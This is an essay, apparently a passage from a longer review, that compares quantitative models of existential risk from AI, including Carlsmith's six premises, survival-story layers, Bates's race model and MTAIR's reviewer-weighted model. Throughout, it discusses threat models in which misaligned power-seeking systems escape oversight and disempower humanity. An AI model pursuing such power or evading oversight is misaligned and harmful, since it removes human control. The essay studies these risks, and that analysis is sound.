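- an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk;
- an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk;
- a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk.

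In the last version, the choice of urn nearly settles the outcome. Safety measures that affect which urn people draw from are therefore more useful there than in the other versions, while measures that affect only the draw from the urn are almost useless.

The survey answers don't show which situation applies. Suppose three quarters of experts are almost certain that aligned systems will be much harder to build, and a quarter think there is almost no chance of this. They might disagree about a technical fact that nobody can change, or about who will be able to build AGI. Perhaps well-funded developers could add an alignment team without much trouble, but smaller groups could not. Limiting access to the technology would then reduce the risk a great deal.

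A single probability doesn't show whether a respondent thinks the outcome depends on chance or is unsure about the facts. One commenter imagined a respondent who thinks survival depends on a literal coin toss in 2040, and another who is unsure whether alignment is very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both would answer 50%, but research into the difficulty of alignment could be valuable to the second respondent and worthless to the first. The 5,000 simulations don't distinguish between these answers, so the share of simulated worlds with a low risk can't guide spending until somebody specifies what makes those worlds differ from the others.

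### If survival is what needs six successes

All of these calculations assume that catastrophe requires every premise to be true. If instead humanity survives only when six things all go right, and each has an even chance of being 90% or 30% likely, the chance of survival has a mean of 4.7% and a median of 2.0%. The risk of catastrophe therefore has a mean of 95.3% and a median of 98.0%. Adding uncertainty to a flat 60% for each condition now raises the median risk instead of lowering it. The same uncertainty would thus make a person who relied on medians more optimistic or more pessimistic, depending on how they had set up the problem. Correlation now lowers the mean risk instead of raising it. If all six conditions for survival are high or low together, the mean risk falls to 73.4%.

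MTAIR calls this a framing effect, but rewording Carlsmith's premises would not produce it. A 65% chance that a premise is true is the same as a 35% chance that it is false, so as long as catastrophe still requires all six premises to be true, the result and its whole distribution are unchanged. The reversal comes from a different claim about the world, that any one of six failures is enough to cause a catastrophe.

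Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the 2021 report, thinks Carlsmith's structure makes the risk look too low because it requires many things to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. In his view, many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Many groups are working on AGI, and he thinks any one of them could cause a catastrophe unless somebody builds an aligned AGI and uses it quickly enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If so, general uncertainty about the future is a reason to worry more.

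The risk depends heavily on the number of developers. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that escaped control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%. Carlsmith's argument can accommodate this because his fourth premise is that *some* deployed systems will fail. All six premises must hold, but a failure by any developer's system can satisfy the fourth. A forecaster who pictures only one developer and one system will underestimate the risk, even with a sound formula.

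Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model ran into this difficulty because the later premises combine several scenarios: a sudden takeover, a quiet one through manipulation and economic pressure, and a gradual one in which people hand over power to a system that appears aligned. Alignment can also be difficult without being impossible, so forecasters have to consider both worlds in which aligned systems help with defence and worlds without aligned systems. To answer the fourth and fifth questions properly, a person would have to estimate the risk in each scenario and weight it by the scenario's probability, which few survey respondents will do.

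The opposing view is that humanity could survive without meeting every condition on a list. People got through earlier dangers without following a complete plan for permanent safety. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that they might also muddle through this one, an outcome known as "success without dignity". A model that requires six planned successes counts every improvised escape as a catastrophe. Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. Soares expects alignment to be extremely hard, progress to be fast and countermeasures to be weak, which leaves little room for improvisation. Someone who expects slow progress with visible warnings can imagine many ways for people to respond.

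Risk estimates based on survey answers are especially sensitive to the model's structure. One commenter worried that people who find extreme probabilities overconfident will answer close to 50% whatever the question is. Six answers of 50% give a risk of 1.6% in Carlsmith's chain (the match with Bates's headline figure is a coincidence) and 98.4% in the reversed one. The commenter thought both results would be equally bad, and suggested taking a weighted average of the probabilities from several models. Bates replied that people who think the risk is disjunctive should publish a model with numbers, as Carlsmith had done.

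Weighting the two versions of the worked example equally gives a risk of 50%. A modest change in those weights would change the estimate more than all the uncertainty about the premises did. Participants in the MTAIR workshop thought the chain of premises was biased towards optimism, but they did not want to replace it with a model equally biased towards pessimism.

### Four ways to survive

One published model does start from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

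- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

They compare these four layers to slices of Swiss cheese, a standard picture in accident prevention, where a hazard gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Any one layer that holds is enough for survival, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four layers' failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

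Despite its emphasis on survival, this model is very different from Soares's, because only one safeguard has to work rather than all of them. Mathematically, it resembles Carlsmith's chain but has fewer steps. The failure of the technical plateau is similar to Carlsmith's timelines premise, and the failure of alignment and oversight overlaps with much of his third, fourth and fifth premises. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues describe Carlsmith's calculation as similar in spirit, with different premises.

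The models calculate a separate result for each of several invented characters instead of using one set of inputs. The table shows the chance that each layer works if the layers above it have failed.

| Layer | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
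| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Two of their other figures need correcting. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, they report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32% (0.75 to the fourth power). They also write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. It is the pessimist's chance of destruction that is 6,561 times the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 34% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about three.

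The choice of average affects this model's result too. Someone who can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist might be undecided about each layer separately. Their mean risk is then 6.25%, the same as the moderate optimist's, and their median is 0.8%. If they instead think one of the two is right about every layer but don't know which, their mean risk is 32.8%. Some correlation between the layers seems likely, because Cappelen and colleagues argue that conflict between humans and AI systems would undermine both alignment and oversight.

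Cappelen and colleagues mainly conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Suppose the two plateaus together give humanity an 80% chance of survival. To estimate the total risk at below 5%, a person must then be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work in the remaining cases. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong commitment, given the problems they raise for each story. For example, a ban requires worldwide agreement among competitors, and oversight of ever more capable systems requires ever more reliable safeguards. But this level of confidence is not unusual, since Carlsmith's original figures imply about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if his first two premises are true.

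Carlsmith's deadline was 2070, however, while the survival stories have to hold for a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues rely on this longer period when they defend their doubts about alignment against critics. A safeguard with a 1% chance of failing in any given decade, independently of other decades, has about a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. Readers who think mainly about this century will therefore tend to give the layers a higher chance of holding than the model calls for.

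*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply in the same journal, says the approach reverses the usual reasoning. Most writers assume that humanity will continue and then look for ways AI could end it, whereas here a decision-maker assumes destruction and looks for ways to avoid it. The starting point does not change the product of the four probabilities, but it does change how the model treats omitted possibilities. Carlsmith's chain counts any route to catastrophe outside its premises as survival, which is why he called his 5% a lower bound, while the survival-story model counts any way of surviving outside its four layers as destruction.

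Cappelen and colleagues mention several candidates for a fifth layer. Misaligned systems might keep one another in check, humans might merge with AI, or attempts to destroy humanity might repeatedly fail through luck. They treat most of these as special cases of alignment or oversight and leave it to the reader to add another layer. A layer with a 20% chance of working would reduce the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%, which is their threshold for a significant risk.

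## A model in which catastrophe and alignment race each other

Bates's survey essay and the argument over averages both assumed the six-premise formula. In a second essay, "The Race to the End of Humanity", he kept the survey answers and changed the formula. He wrote it for a contest in which Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in prizes. One of the contest's two questions was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI, given that someone develops AGI by 2070.

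Health economists distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about its structure. Parameters are the values that go into the model, such as Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty. Structure is the choice of which quantities to include and how to combine them. Analysts can study parameter uncertainty by varying the values within one model, but for structural uncertainty, *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* recommends comparing models with different structures. *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines* lists the choice between a static and a dynamic model as structural, and Bates examined this choice.

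He thought people working on AI risk had put far too much effort into estimating parameters. They had surveys, prediction markets and elaborate forecasts of computing power to supply the inputs, but Carlsmith's was the only model structure they had to put them into. He wrote his essay to show by example that a single overlooked structural assumption could change the answer substantially.

### A chain without a clock

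Carlsmith's six-premise chain has a deadline of 2070 but doesn't model when events happen before then. Suppose an AI catastrophe would happen in 2055 unless researchers solved alignment first, and that they would solve it in 2050. The formula can't represent this order of events, so a forecaster can only account for it informally, by lowering one of the six probabilities.

Bates compares the chain of premises to a hurdles race with one runner, who destroys humanity on reaching the finish. Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives the probability that the runner clears every hurdle. If there are other runners, the relevant probability is that this one finishes first. Bates did not think Carlsmith had made a mistake, because a rough order of magnitude was enough to establish whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk at all. The contest, however, required a finer estimate.

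The idea came from Apart Research, an AI safety group. Its post *Safety timelines* describes a meeting of fourteen people in London, most of whom had a date in mind for AGI. Very few had considered when alignment would be solved, and the dates they gave ran to about 2037. For illustration, the post treats the date of a solution as a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years. When this distribution is compared with a public forecast for a weak form of AGI, the solution comes first about 59% of the time. Bates compares the date of a solution with the date of the catastrophe instead of the arrival of AGI, which gives alignment researchers more time.

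### The three competitors

In Bates's model, an out-of-control AI competes with a good AI outcome and with unrelated catastrophes. Each step from one event to the next has a probability and a waiting time. In each simulation run, the computer adds up the waiting times leading to each outcome, and the run ends with whichever outcome occurs first.

| Event | Origin | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is invented | Carlsmith's timelines premise, set to 100% | Before 2070 |
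| Incentives, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures, disempowerment, catastrophe | The rest of Carlsmith's chain | After AGI is invented |
| People use an AI to cause a catastrophe | The misuse step from Bates's first essay | A single check if AI causes a catastrophe |
| Researchers fully solve alignment | New | At a date taken from the survey |
| Another cause, such as an asteroid or a pandemic, wipes out humanity | New | Any time after AGI is invented |
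| A totalitarian government takes permanent control of the world | New | Any time from now |

The model includes alignment twice. In the chain of premises, it represents the possibility that aligned systems are so easy to build that nobody has to do much work. The separate alignment event, which competes with catastrophe, covers the case where the problem is hard but solvable and extra time could help.

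Bates fixed the probabilities at their means and varied only the dates, which he drew at random from the 2022 survey. He did this to rule out the possibility that the sampling method from his first essay was producing the result. Fixing the probabilities doesn't change the average risk, so his starting figure is close to the 9.65% arithmetic mean he reported in that essay rather than its headline figure of 1.6%.

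### From 9.8% to 6.7%

If the model ignores timing, the survey answers give about an 18% chance of an AI catastrophe of either kind once AGI exists. The chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 9.8%, which falls to 6.7% when the model includes timing.

That is a fall of 3.1 percentage points, or about 32%. Bates at one point calls it an "approximate 30% increase", which is a slip, since the surrounding sentences and the summary describe a decrease. He also writes that nearly half of the probability moved to other competitors, although by his figures the out-of-control outcome lost a little under a third of its probability.

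He cautions that the fall exaggerates the gain in safety, because quite a lot of the probability went to other bad outcomes, such as nuclear war and totalitarian rule. For unrelated catastrophes to account for even one of the 3.1 points, they would have to come first in about a tenth of the worlds where AI would otherwise have destroyed humanity. Natural disasters are far too rare for that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that all natural existential risks together amount to about 1 in 10,000 per century.

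The date of AGI affects the result only in the version with a clock. There, moving its invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the out-of-control risk, because alignment researchers have more time to finish.

### Why comparing medians misleads

The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and the median for alignment was 2060. A model using only these medians would always put alignment a few years after catastrophe.

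Suppose instead that the catastrophe date follows a normal distribution centred on 2055, the alignment date follows one centred on 2060, both have a standard deviation of 20 years, and the two are independent. The gap between them, alignment minus catastrophe, then has a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of

√(20² + 20²) ≈ 28.3 years.

Alignment comes first when the gap is negative. Zero is about 0.18 standard deviations (5/28.3) below the mean, so a normally distributed gap is negative about 43% of the time. If alignment always prevented catastrophe when it came first, a 9.8% risk would fall to 5.6%.

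Bates's figure is higher, at 6.7%, partly because some respondents gave no date for alignment. He took this to mean that they thought alignment was impossible, and made it impossible in the corresponding simulations.

Health economists know this problem well. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* points out that most decision models are non-linear, so running one on the average inputs doesn't give the average output. A race is an extreme case, because moving one date by a day can change which event comes first. The spread of the dates therefore changes the mean risk a great deal, unlike the spread of the probabilities. With a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 20, alignment would come first only 24% of the time.

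The result also depends on how the two dates are correlated, because fast progress in AI could both bring the catastrophe forward and give alignment researchers better tools. With a correlation of 0.8, alignment would come first in about 35% of the races in the example instead of 43%. Drawing each date from a random respondent ignores any such link. About 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and a few more put the two at almost the same date. If each simulated race had used one person's pair of dates, and nothing else had affected the result, the risk would have fallen to roughly 7.8%, so a good part of the drop to 6.7% may come from mixing different people's answers.

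### What a solution has to achieve

Adding competitors can't raise an AI's chance of finishing first. The AI completes its course in 9.8% of simulations, and another competitor can only lower that share by beating it in some of them. The structure Bates chose therefore fixed the direction of the result before he entered any dates. The survey and his definition of alignment determined only how far the probability fell.

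That definition is generous because it has alignment permanently eliminate the risk from out-of-control AI everywhere. Bates admits that he may have been "over-zealous" and that people might settle for a solution that only reduces the risk to a tolerable level.

The effect of relaxing the definition is easy to estimate. If alignment arrives in time in a share *s* of the worlds heading for catastrophe, and removes a fraction *e* of the danger in them, the remaining risk is

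9.8% × (1 − *s* × *e*).

If alignment accounts for all of Bates's fall in risk, *s* is about 32%. A perfect solution then gives a risk of 6.7%, one that removes half the danger gives 8.25%, and one that removes none leaves it at 9.8%. Time can therefore reduce the risk through alignment only if a solution that arrives late still works.

Only one respondent expected researchers to solve alignment before anyone invents AGI. So in nearly all the races where the solution comes before the catastrophe, powerful systems already exist, and some may already be misaligned and in use. The solution would have to reach every developer and deal with those systems. If each race used one respondent's own dates and only a solution found before the invention of AGI counted, the risk would be about 9.6%, compared with 7.8% when a solution can come at any time before the catastrophe. Most of the benefit of solving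 alignment in the model depends on the assumption that a method for building safe AI also neutralises unsafe AI already running.

Bates considered this difficulty in a footnote. He suggests that before people have handed power to AI systems, a reliable test for misalignment might be enough to persuade governments to ban the unsafe ones. Afterwards, humanity would need something more like a weapon. In an exploratory run, he counted such a test as a success if it came before anyone exposed an AI to high-risk inputs, which moved a significant share of the probability from AI catastrophe to alignment. The run is a useful check because it changed only the definition of "solved" and kept the timing assumptions the same. He also tried to include partial solutions, but called the results "mixed" and left partial solutions switched off in the main model.

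The fall therefore results from both the structure and the definition, and the survey contains no evidence for the definition. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* notes that analysts usually present results under several structures without formally measuring how plausible each one is. Bates's comparison also lacks such a measure. Weighting his two versions equally would give a risk of 8.25%, but nothing in the essay supports those weights over any others.

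### Counting the same progress twice

The 9.8% may already allow for progress on alignment. Carlsmith considered that "50 years is a long time to make progress" when he estimated how difficult alignment would be. His estimate for disempowerment also allowed for the world responding to early failures. He writes that accidents could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and global bans, and he thinks these measures, together with continuing work on alignment, could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

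Bates's respondents may have reasoned in the same way. His question about alignment difficulty concerned systems that are harder to build "at first", which leaves room for later progress, but the question about disempowerment has no such limit. A respondent who expected researchers to find a solution during the crisis should have given a lower answer to the disempowerment question. Using that respondent's alignment date in the race would then remove some catastrophes that their answer had already excluded.

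Other estimates have the same problem. *Safety timelines* notes in a footnote that many published probabilities of doom already assume that safety work will take place, though people seldom mention this. McAleese likewise observes that Ord's 10% estimate for AI this century already accounts for the serious effort humanity will probably make to reduce the risk. For a baseline without that effort, McAleese guessed that the risk from superintelligent AI would be 50% if someone built it immediately, in 2022.

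A new survey could fix this by asking for the chance of catastrophe if nobody made further progress on alignment. Without that survey, 6.7% is the right adjustment only if the original respondents ignored future progress, and 9.8% is closer if they fully accounted for it.

### Time as the only bottleneck

Bates calls his model "extremely inelegant". Textbooks advise against adding time to a decision tree, but he did so to stay close to Carlsmith's structure and isolate the effect of time. For further work, he recommends methods designed to model events over time, such as discrete event simulation, which processes events in the order they occur.

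The more important limitation is that, in the model, alignment gets closer simply because time passes. Bates concedes that a lack of money or expertise might be holding it up, and that governments could speed up or slow down research in response to the risk. His model leaves out these possibilities. He also has little confidence in its estimate that delaying AGI by one year raises the chance of a good AI future by about 0.1 percentage points.

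That estimate omits the risk of extinction from other causes during the delay. The model allows such extinction only after AGI is invented, which makes sense for a question that assumes its invention but not for measuring the value of a delay. Moving AGI to 2070 adds 46 years in which a pandemic or a nuclear war could end civilisation. McAleese does include this risk. He guesses that each year of alignment research lowers AI risk by about 1 percentage point, so a delay is worthwhile only if it raises all other existential risks by less than that per year. With Bates's figure of 0.1 points, the increase would have to be less than 0.1 points per year.

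In a model that doesn't use the six premises, the effect of slowing AI development depends heavily on what people do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. In the model, safety research lowers the danger gradually rather than all at once. If the laboratory slows down without doing more safety research, people are exposed to the systems already in use for longer, and each advance to a stronger system remains as risky as before.

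In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance falls to 8% if the laboratory first spends up to a year on safety research, then resumes development and keeps putting its spare computing power into safety. These figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

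People could also believe they have solved alignment when they have not. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the lethality of mistakes is as much of an obstacle as the lack of time. Its example is the old consensus that the Sun goes around the Earth, which astronomers could hold for centuries without disaster, until Galileo's telescope produced evidence that was hard to ignore. Bates's model leaves out worlds in which developers release a dangerous system because they wrongly think they have solved alignment.

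## An interactive model that weighs experts and outside views

Bates's second essay changed the formula, but the MTAIR project kept the multiplication. The project worked instead on whose estimates to include, how much weight to give each person's view, and how much weight to give the whole chain relative to arguments that don't use it. It developed this model in two stages, and only the second used Carlsmith's premises.

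### A map without probabilities

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI alignment and how they depend on one another. In 2021 David Manheim, Aryeh Englander, Daniel Eth, Cottier and others began publishing a much larger version. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year of work.

The map starts from inputs such as progress in hardware, progress in neuroscience and competition between developers. These lead to questions about how people might build "high-level machine intelligence", how suddenly its abilities might grow, and whether training might give a system objectives of its own. In one of the two kinds of bad outcome, a single system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people gradually lose control without anyone seizing it. An arrow from one question to another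 means that learning about the first should change the estimate for the second, whether or not there is a causal link.

The map apparently did not draw on the 2021 report. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team's summary report, names the Cottier–Shah diagram in its abstract as the work it builds on, and so does the team's introductory post. Neither mentions Carlsmith. The map's structure also shows no sign of the six premises, since it has many branching disputes instead of a single line of premises. Still, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda both gave the MTAIR team feedback and reviewed Carlsmith's report, and the team's literature review may have included it.

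The team planned from the start to add numbers by collecting experts' estimates for the questions on the map, letting users replace them, and running Monte Carlo simulations with estimates from a subset of the experts or a weighted average across them. The numerical model that followed in 2023 kept this plan but applied it to a much simpler structure. Sammy Martin, who had worked on the map, also made a poster with Ward at Imperial College London, *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, which cites nothing later than 2022. It presents the six premises with Carlsmith's original probabilities and multiplies them to get 5%.

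Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) then built the chain into an interactive model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They took the causal argument from Carlsmith and kept the first stage's Analytica software, idea of weighting experts, and interest in analogies. Numerical models of this kind are still unusual. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as primarily qualitative.

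### Six inputs and seven statements

The model runs in a web browser and has about 150 objects, counting inputs, calculations and results. The user picks a deadline (2070 by default) and then sets six sliders, one for each premise. The deadline doesn't enter the calculation, so a user who moves it to 2100 has to raise the probabilities by hand.

The model multiplies the six values and shows the running product after each step, so a user can see which steps lower the risk estimate most. One example in the article ends at 0.37%, which the authors say many AI safety specialists would consider extremely optimistic.

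The model has six sliders, but Martin and colleagues state the argument in seven steps. They split Carlsmith's fourth premise into two steps, one for the deployment of misaligned systems and one for the damage those systems do. Users still enter a single number for the two steps together.

The rewording also changes the meaning slightly. Carlsmith's version says that some systems do seek power in high-impact ways, while the new version says that misaligned systems are *capable* of causing a large global catastrophe when deployed. A system can be capable of something it never does, so someone who takes the new statement literally should give it a higher probability than the original.

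### What the reviewers answered

Users can replace their own six numbers with those of the people who reviewed the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Twelve reviewers allowed Carlsmith to publish their answers. The table gives their estimates for each premise, conditional on the earlier ones, followed by their product and the overall risk each reviewer stated. A dash means the reviewer gave no usable figure.

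| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
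| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
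| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |

Among the nine complete sets, the highest product is about two million times the lowest. Some reviewers also reach similar totals for different reasons. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%, but Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer expects them and thinks early warnings will probably prevent serious failures. A model that used only their totals would hide this disagreement.

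Aschenbrenner stands out on the last premise, giving disempowerment an even chance of being a catastrophe. He thinks a system that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones. Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because he gives 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. He wanted more of a positive argument that capable systems would seek power.

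Martin and colleagues report a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, which appears to come from multiplying the median answers to each premise. For the nine complete sets of answers, those medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%. A slightly different treatment of the incomplete answers would account for the remaining difference. The model's "Median of all reviewers" option also appears to work this way. The figure can't be the median of the reviewers' overall results, since the nine complete products have a median of 3.5% and the twelve stated risks have a median of about 3%. So 9.15% describes a hypothetical reviewer who gives the median answer to every premise, and six of the nine complete products are lower.

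The model returns no value for Soares, Wallace and the second anonymous reviewer because, according to the article, they were reluctant to accept the decomposition into six premises. Leaving out Soares matters most, since he gave the highest risk of all. The nine complete products have an arithmetic mean of 11.2%, but including the three reviewers' stated risks raises it to about 15%.

Some reviewers also doubted the totals that their own answers implied. In a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that his 0.4% surprised him, that he would have predicted a couple of percent, and that the long chain of premises might have biased him downwards. Kokotajlo gave 65%, well above the 43.5% that his answers multiply to, because he distrusts arguments with many stages. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects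 that the report is framed around avoiding a catastrophe when it should be framed around reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely, and he thinks this leads reviewers to give low estimates. The model uses all their answers to the six questions without adjustment, so any such bias affects its results.

The dates of the reviews matter for reproducing the figures. The article dates them to August 2022, but Aschenbrenner (2021) wrote his answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* a year earlier. Carlsmith added Lifland's review to the public collection in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, weeks before the article appeared. He published the estimates of 21 superforecasters in October 2023, too late for the article to include them.

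### A curve fitted to the spread of opinion

The six sliders produce a single probability. To represent second-order uncertainty, which the authors call meta-uncertainty, the model replaces each slider value with a logit-normal distribution. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

An even chance has a logit of 0, and a probability of 65% has a logit of about 0.6. Logits become very large and negative as probabilities approach 0, and very large and positive as they approach 1. A logit-normal distribution is a bell curve on this scale. Its draws always convert back to probabilities between 0 and 1, whereas a bell curve placed directly on the probabilities could give values outside that range.

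For each premise, the model converts the reviewers' answers to logits and calculates their variance. It then centres a bell curve with that variance on the estimate the user has chosen. The centre and the spread have separate menus, so users can combine their own six estimates with a spread based on how much the reviewers disagreed. The model draws independently from the six curves and multiplies the results.

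With so few reviewers, one unusual answer can determine the width of a curve. On alignment difficulty, the nine reviewers with complete answers have a standard deviation of 2.6 on the logit scale. With a median of 65%, that puts about two thirds of the draws between 12% and 96%. Leaving out Thorstad's 0.1% reduces the standard deviation to 1.0, which narrows the range to between 40% and 84% if the median stays the same. The other eight reviewers broadly agree that the answer is somewhere in the middle, but values near 0 and 1 are quite likely under the curve fitted to all nine.

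The article gives two sets of figures for the resulting risk. In the introductory tour, 10% of experts put the risk above 17%, and 5% put it above 27%. In the later section on meta-uncertainty, half put it below 1%, and 10% put it above 15%. The tour centres its curve on the "Median of all reviewers" and sets the width to "Reviewer's spread". The later curve also uses the reviewers' spread, but its centre is the median of "selected" reviewers, whom the article doesn't name. Choosing reviewers with lower estimates, or Carlsmith's own figures, would shift the curve down, so the two sets of figures are compatible. However, only the first comes with enough detail for a reader to reproduce it.

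The phrase "10% of experts" is misleading in both places because these are percentages of simulated draws. Three of the twelve reviewers (25%) put the risk above 27%, compared with 5% of the draws. Four (33%) put it below 1%, compared with half of the draws. The simulation produces too few high results because independent draws rarely reproduce a run of high answers like Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. The model also allows users to select reviewers one by one, which represents their views more accurately.

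### Two credences from outside the chain

Many people doubt the whole argument without objecting to any particular premise, so they can't express their doubt by moving one of six sliders. Martin and colleagues quote a typical objection, which is that the predictions are abstract and depend on many steps, and that arguments like that are "fairly often wrong in unexpected ways". They see the same attitude in a forecasting tournament where superforecasters and AI safety specialists agreed on many numerical predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it.

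The model therefore has a place for outside views, which are estimates that compare a question with a class of similar cases instead of working through its causes. Carlsmith's chain is an inside view. The article discusses five comparisons:

- Second species: humans displaced other animals because intelligence confers power, so a more intelligent kind of machine might displace humans.
- Arguments about existential risk: earlier predictions of disaster, some of them detailed and apparently well supported, have often been wrong.
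- Most important century: if AI could end human history in the next few decades, this is an extraordinarily unusual period, which seems unlikely in advance.
- Futurism: people who predict the distant future without regular feedback have a poor record, and AI alignment research relies heavily on abstract concepts.
- Transformative technology: forecasters often overestimate how much a new technology will change, and AI has had earlier periods of excitement followed by disappointment.

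Not all of these comparisons lower the risk estimate. The second-species analogy raises it, and people have examined that analogy since Alan Turing's time, much longer than they have examined Carlsmith's premises. In reply to the most-important-century argument, Karnofsky holds that economic growth is now so fast by historical standards that it can't continue for more than a few thousand years, so a dramatic change in roughly this period is not so surprising.

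Disaster predictions might have a poor record partly because of what the article calls sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how strongly people will react to a danger. A warning usually describes what will happen if nobody acts, so treating it as a forecast leaves out the action it may provoke. The article gives the Cold War as an example of a danger that hostile governments managed to avoid.

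The user reads the considerations and enters two credences between 0 and 1, where 0 means the considerations imply no risk and 1 means they imply certain catastrophe. In the influence diagram, dashed arrows run from the considerations to the credences to show that the considerations should influence the user's thinking but don't enter the arithmetic.

### From weights to one figure

The user then sets weights at three levels: among the people who supplied estimates for the chain, between the two outside views, and between the chain and the outside views as a whole. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1. If the chain has a weight of *W*, and the weights work in the ordinary way, the final figure is

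(*W* × risk from the chain + risk from the outside views) / (*W* + 1).

Suppose the chain gives 9.15% and the outside views give 2%. The combined risk is 7.4% if the chain gets three times the weight of the outside views, as in the article's example, and 5.6% if the weights are equal. A user who finds the second-species analogy convincing might instead put the outside views at 40%, which raises the combined risk to 16.9% with the 3-to-1 weighting and 24.6% with equal weights.

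Participants in the workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside views more influence than the default setting does. They had in mind reasons for scepticism, such as that financial markets in 2023 did not seem to be pricing in transformative AI soon, and that arguments about alignment had not been widely scrutinised. But as the example shows, equal weights lower the estimated risk only for users whose outside credences are below the figure from the chain.

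The authors call their method "at least one stab" at the problem, and think it is almost impossible to merge inside and outside views in any deep way. They write that the reviewers disagree too much for an average of their estimates to be a credible basis for calculating expected utility. Yet the model's final output includes such an average whenever a user gives weight to several reviewers.

### What the average can mean

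The weights have a clear meaning if they are probabilities that the chain is sound or unsound. The formula is then an ordinary piece of probability theory:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(unsound) × P(catastrophe | unsound).

A weight of 3 corresponds to a 75% chance that Carlsmith's chain is a sound guide. The second half of the formula should use the risk of catastrophe *if the chain is wrong*, but the model has users enter how strongly the outside considerations support a catastrophe by themselves. These two figures can differ widely. If the chain fails because nobody ever builds AI systems that plan strategically, the second-species analogy probably fails too. A user who entered 40% because of the analogy might give only 5% after assuming that the chain was wrong, and the combined risk would fall from 16.9% to 8.1%.

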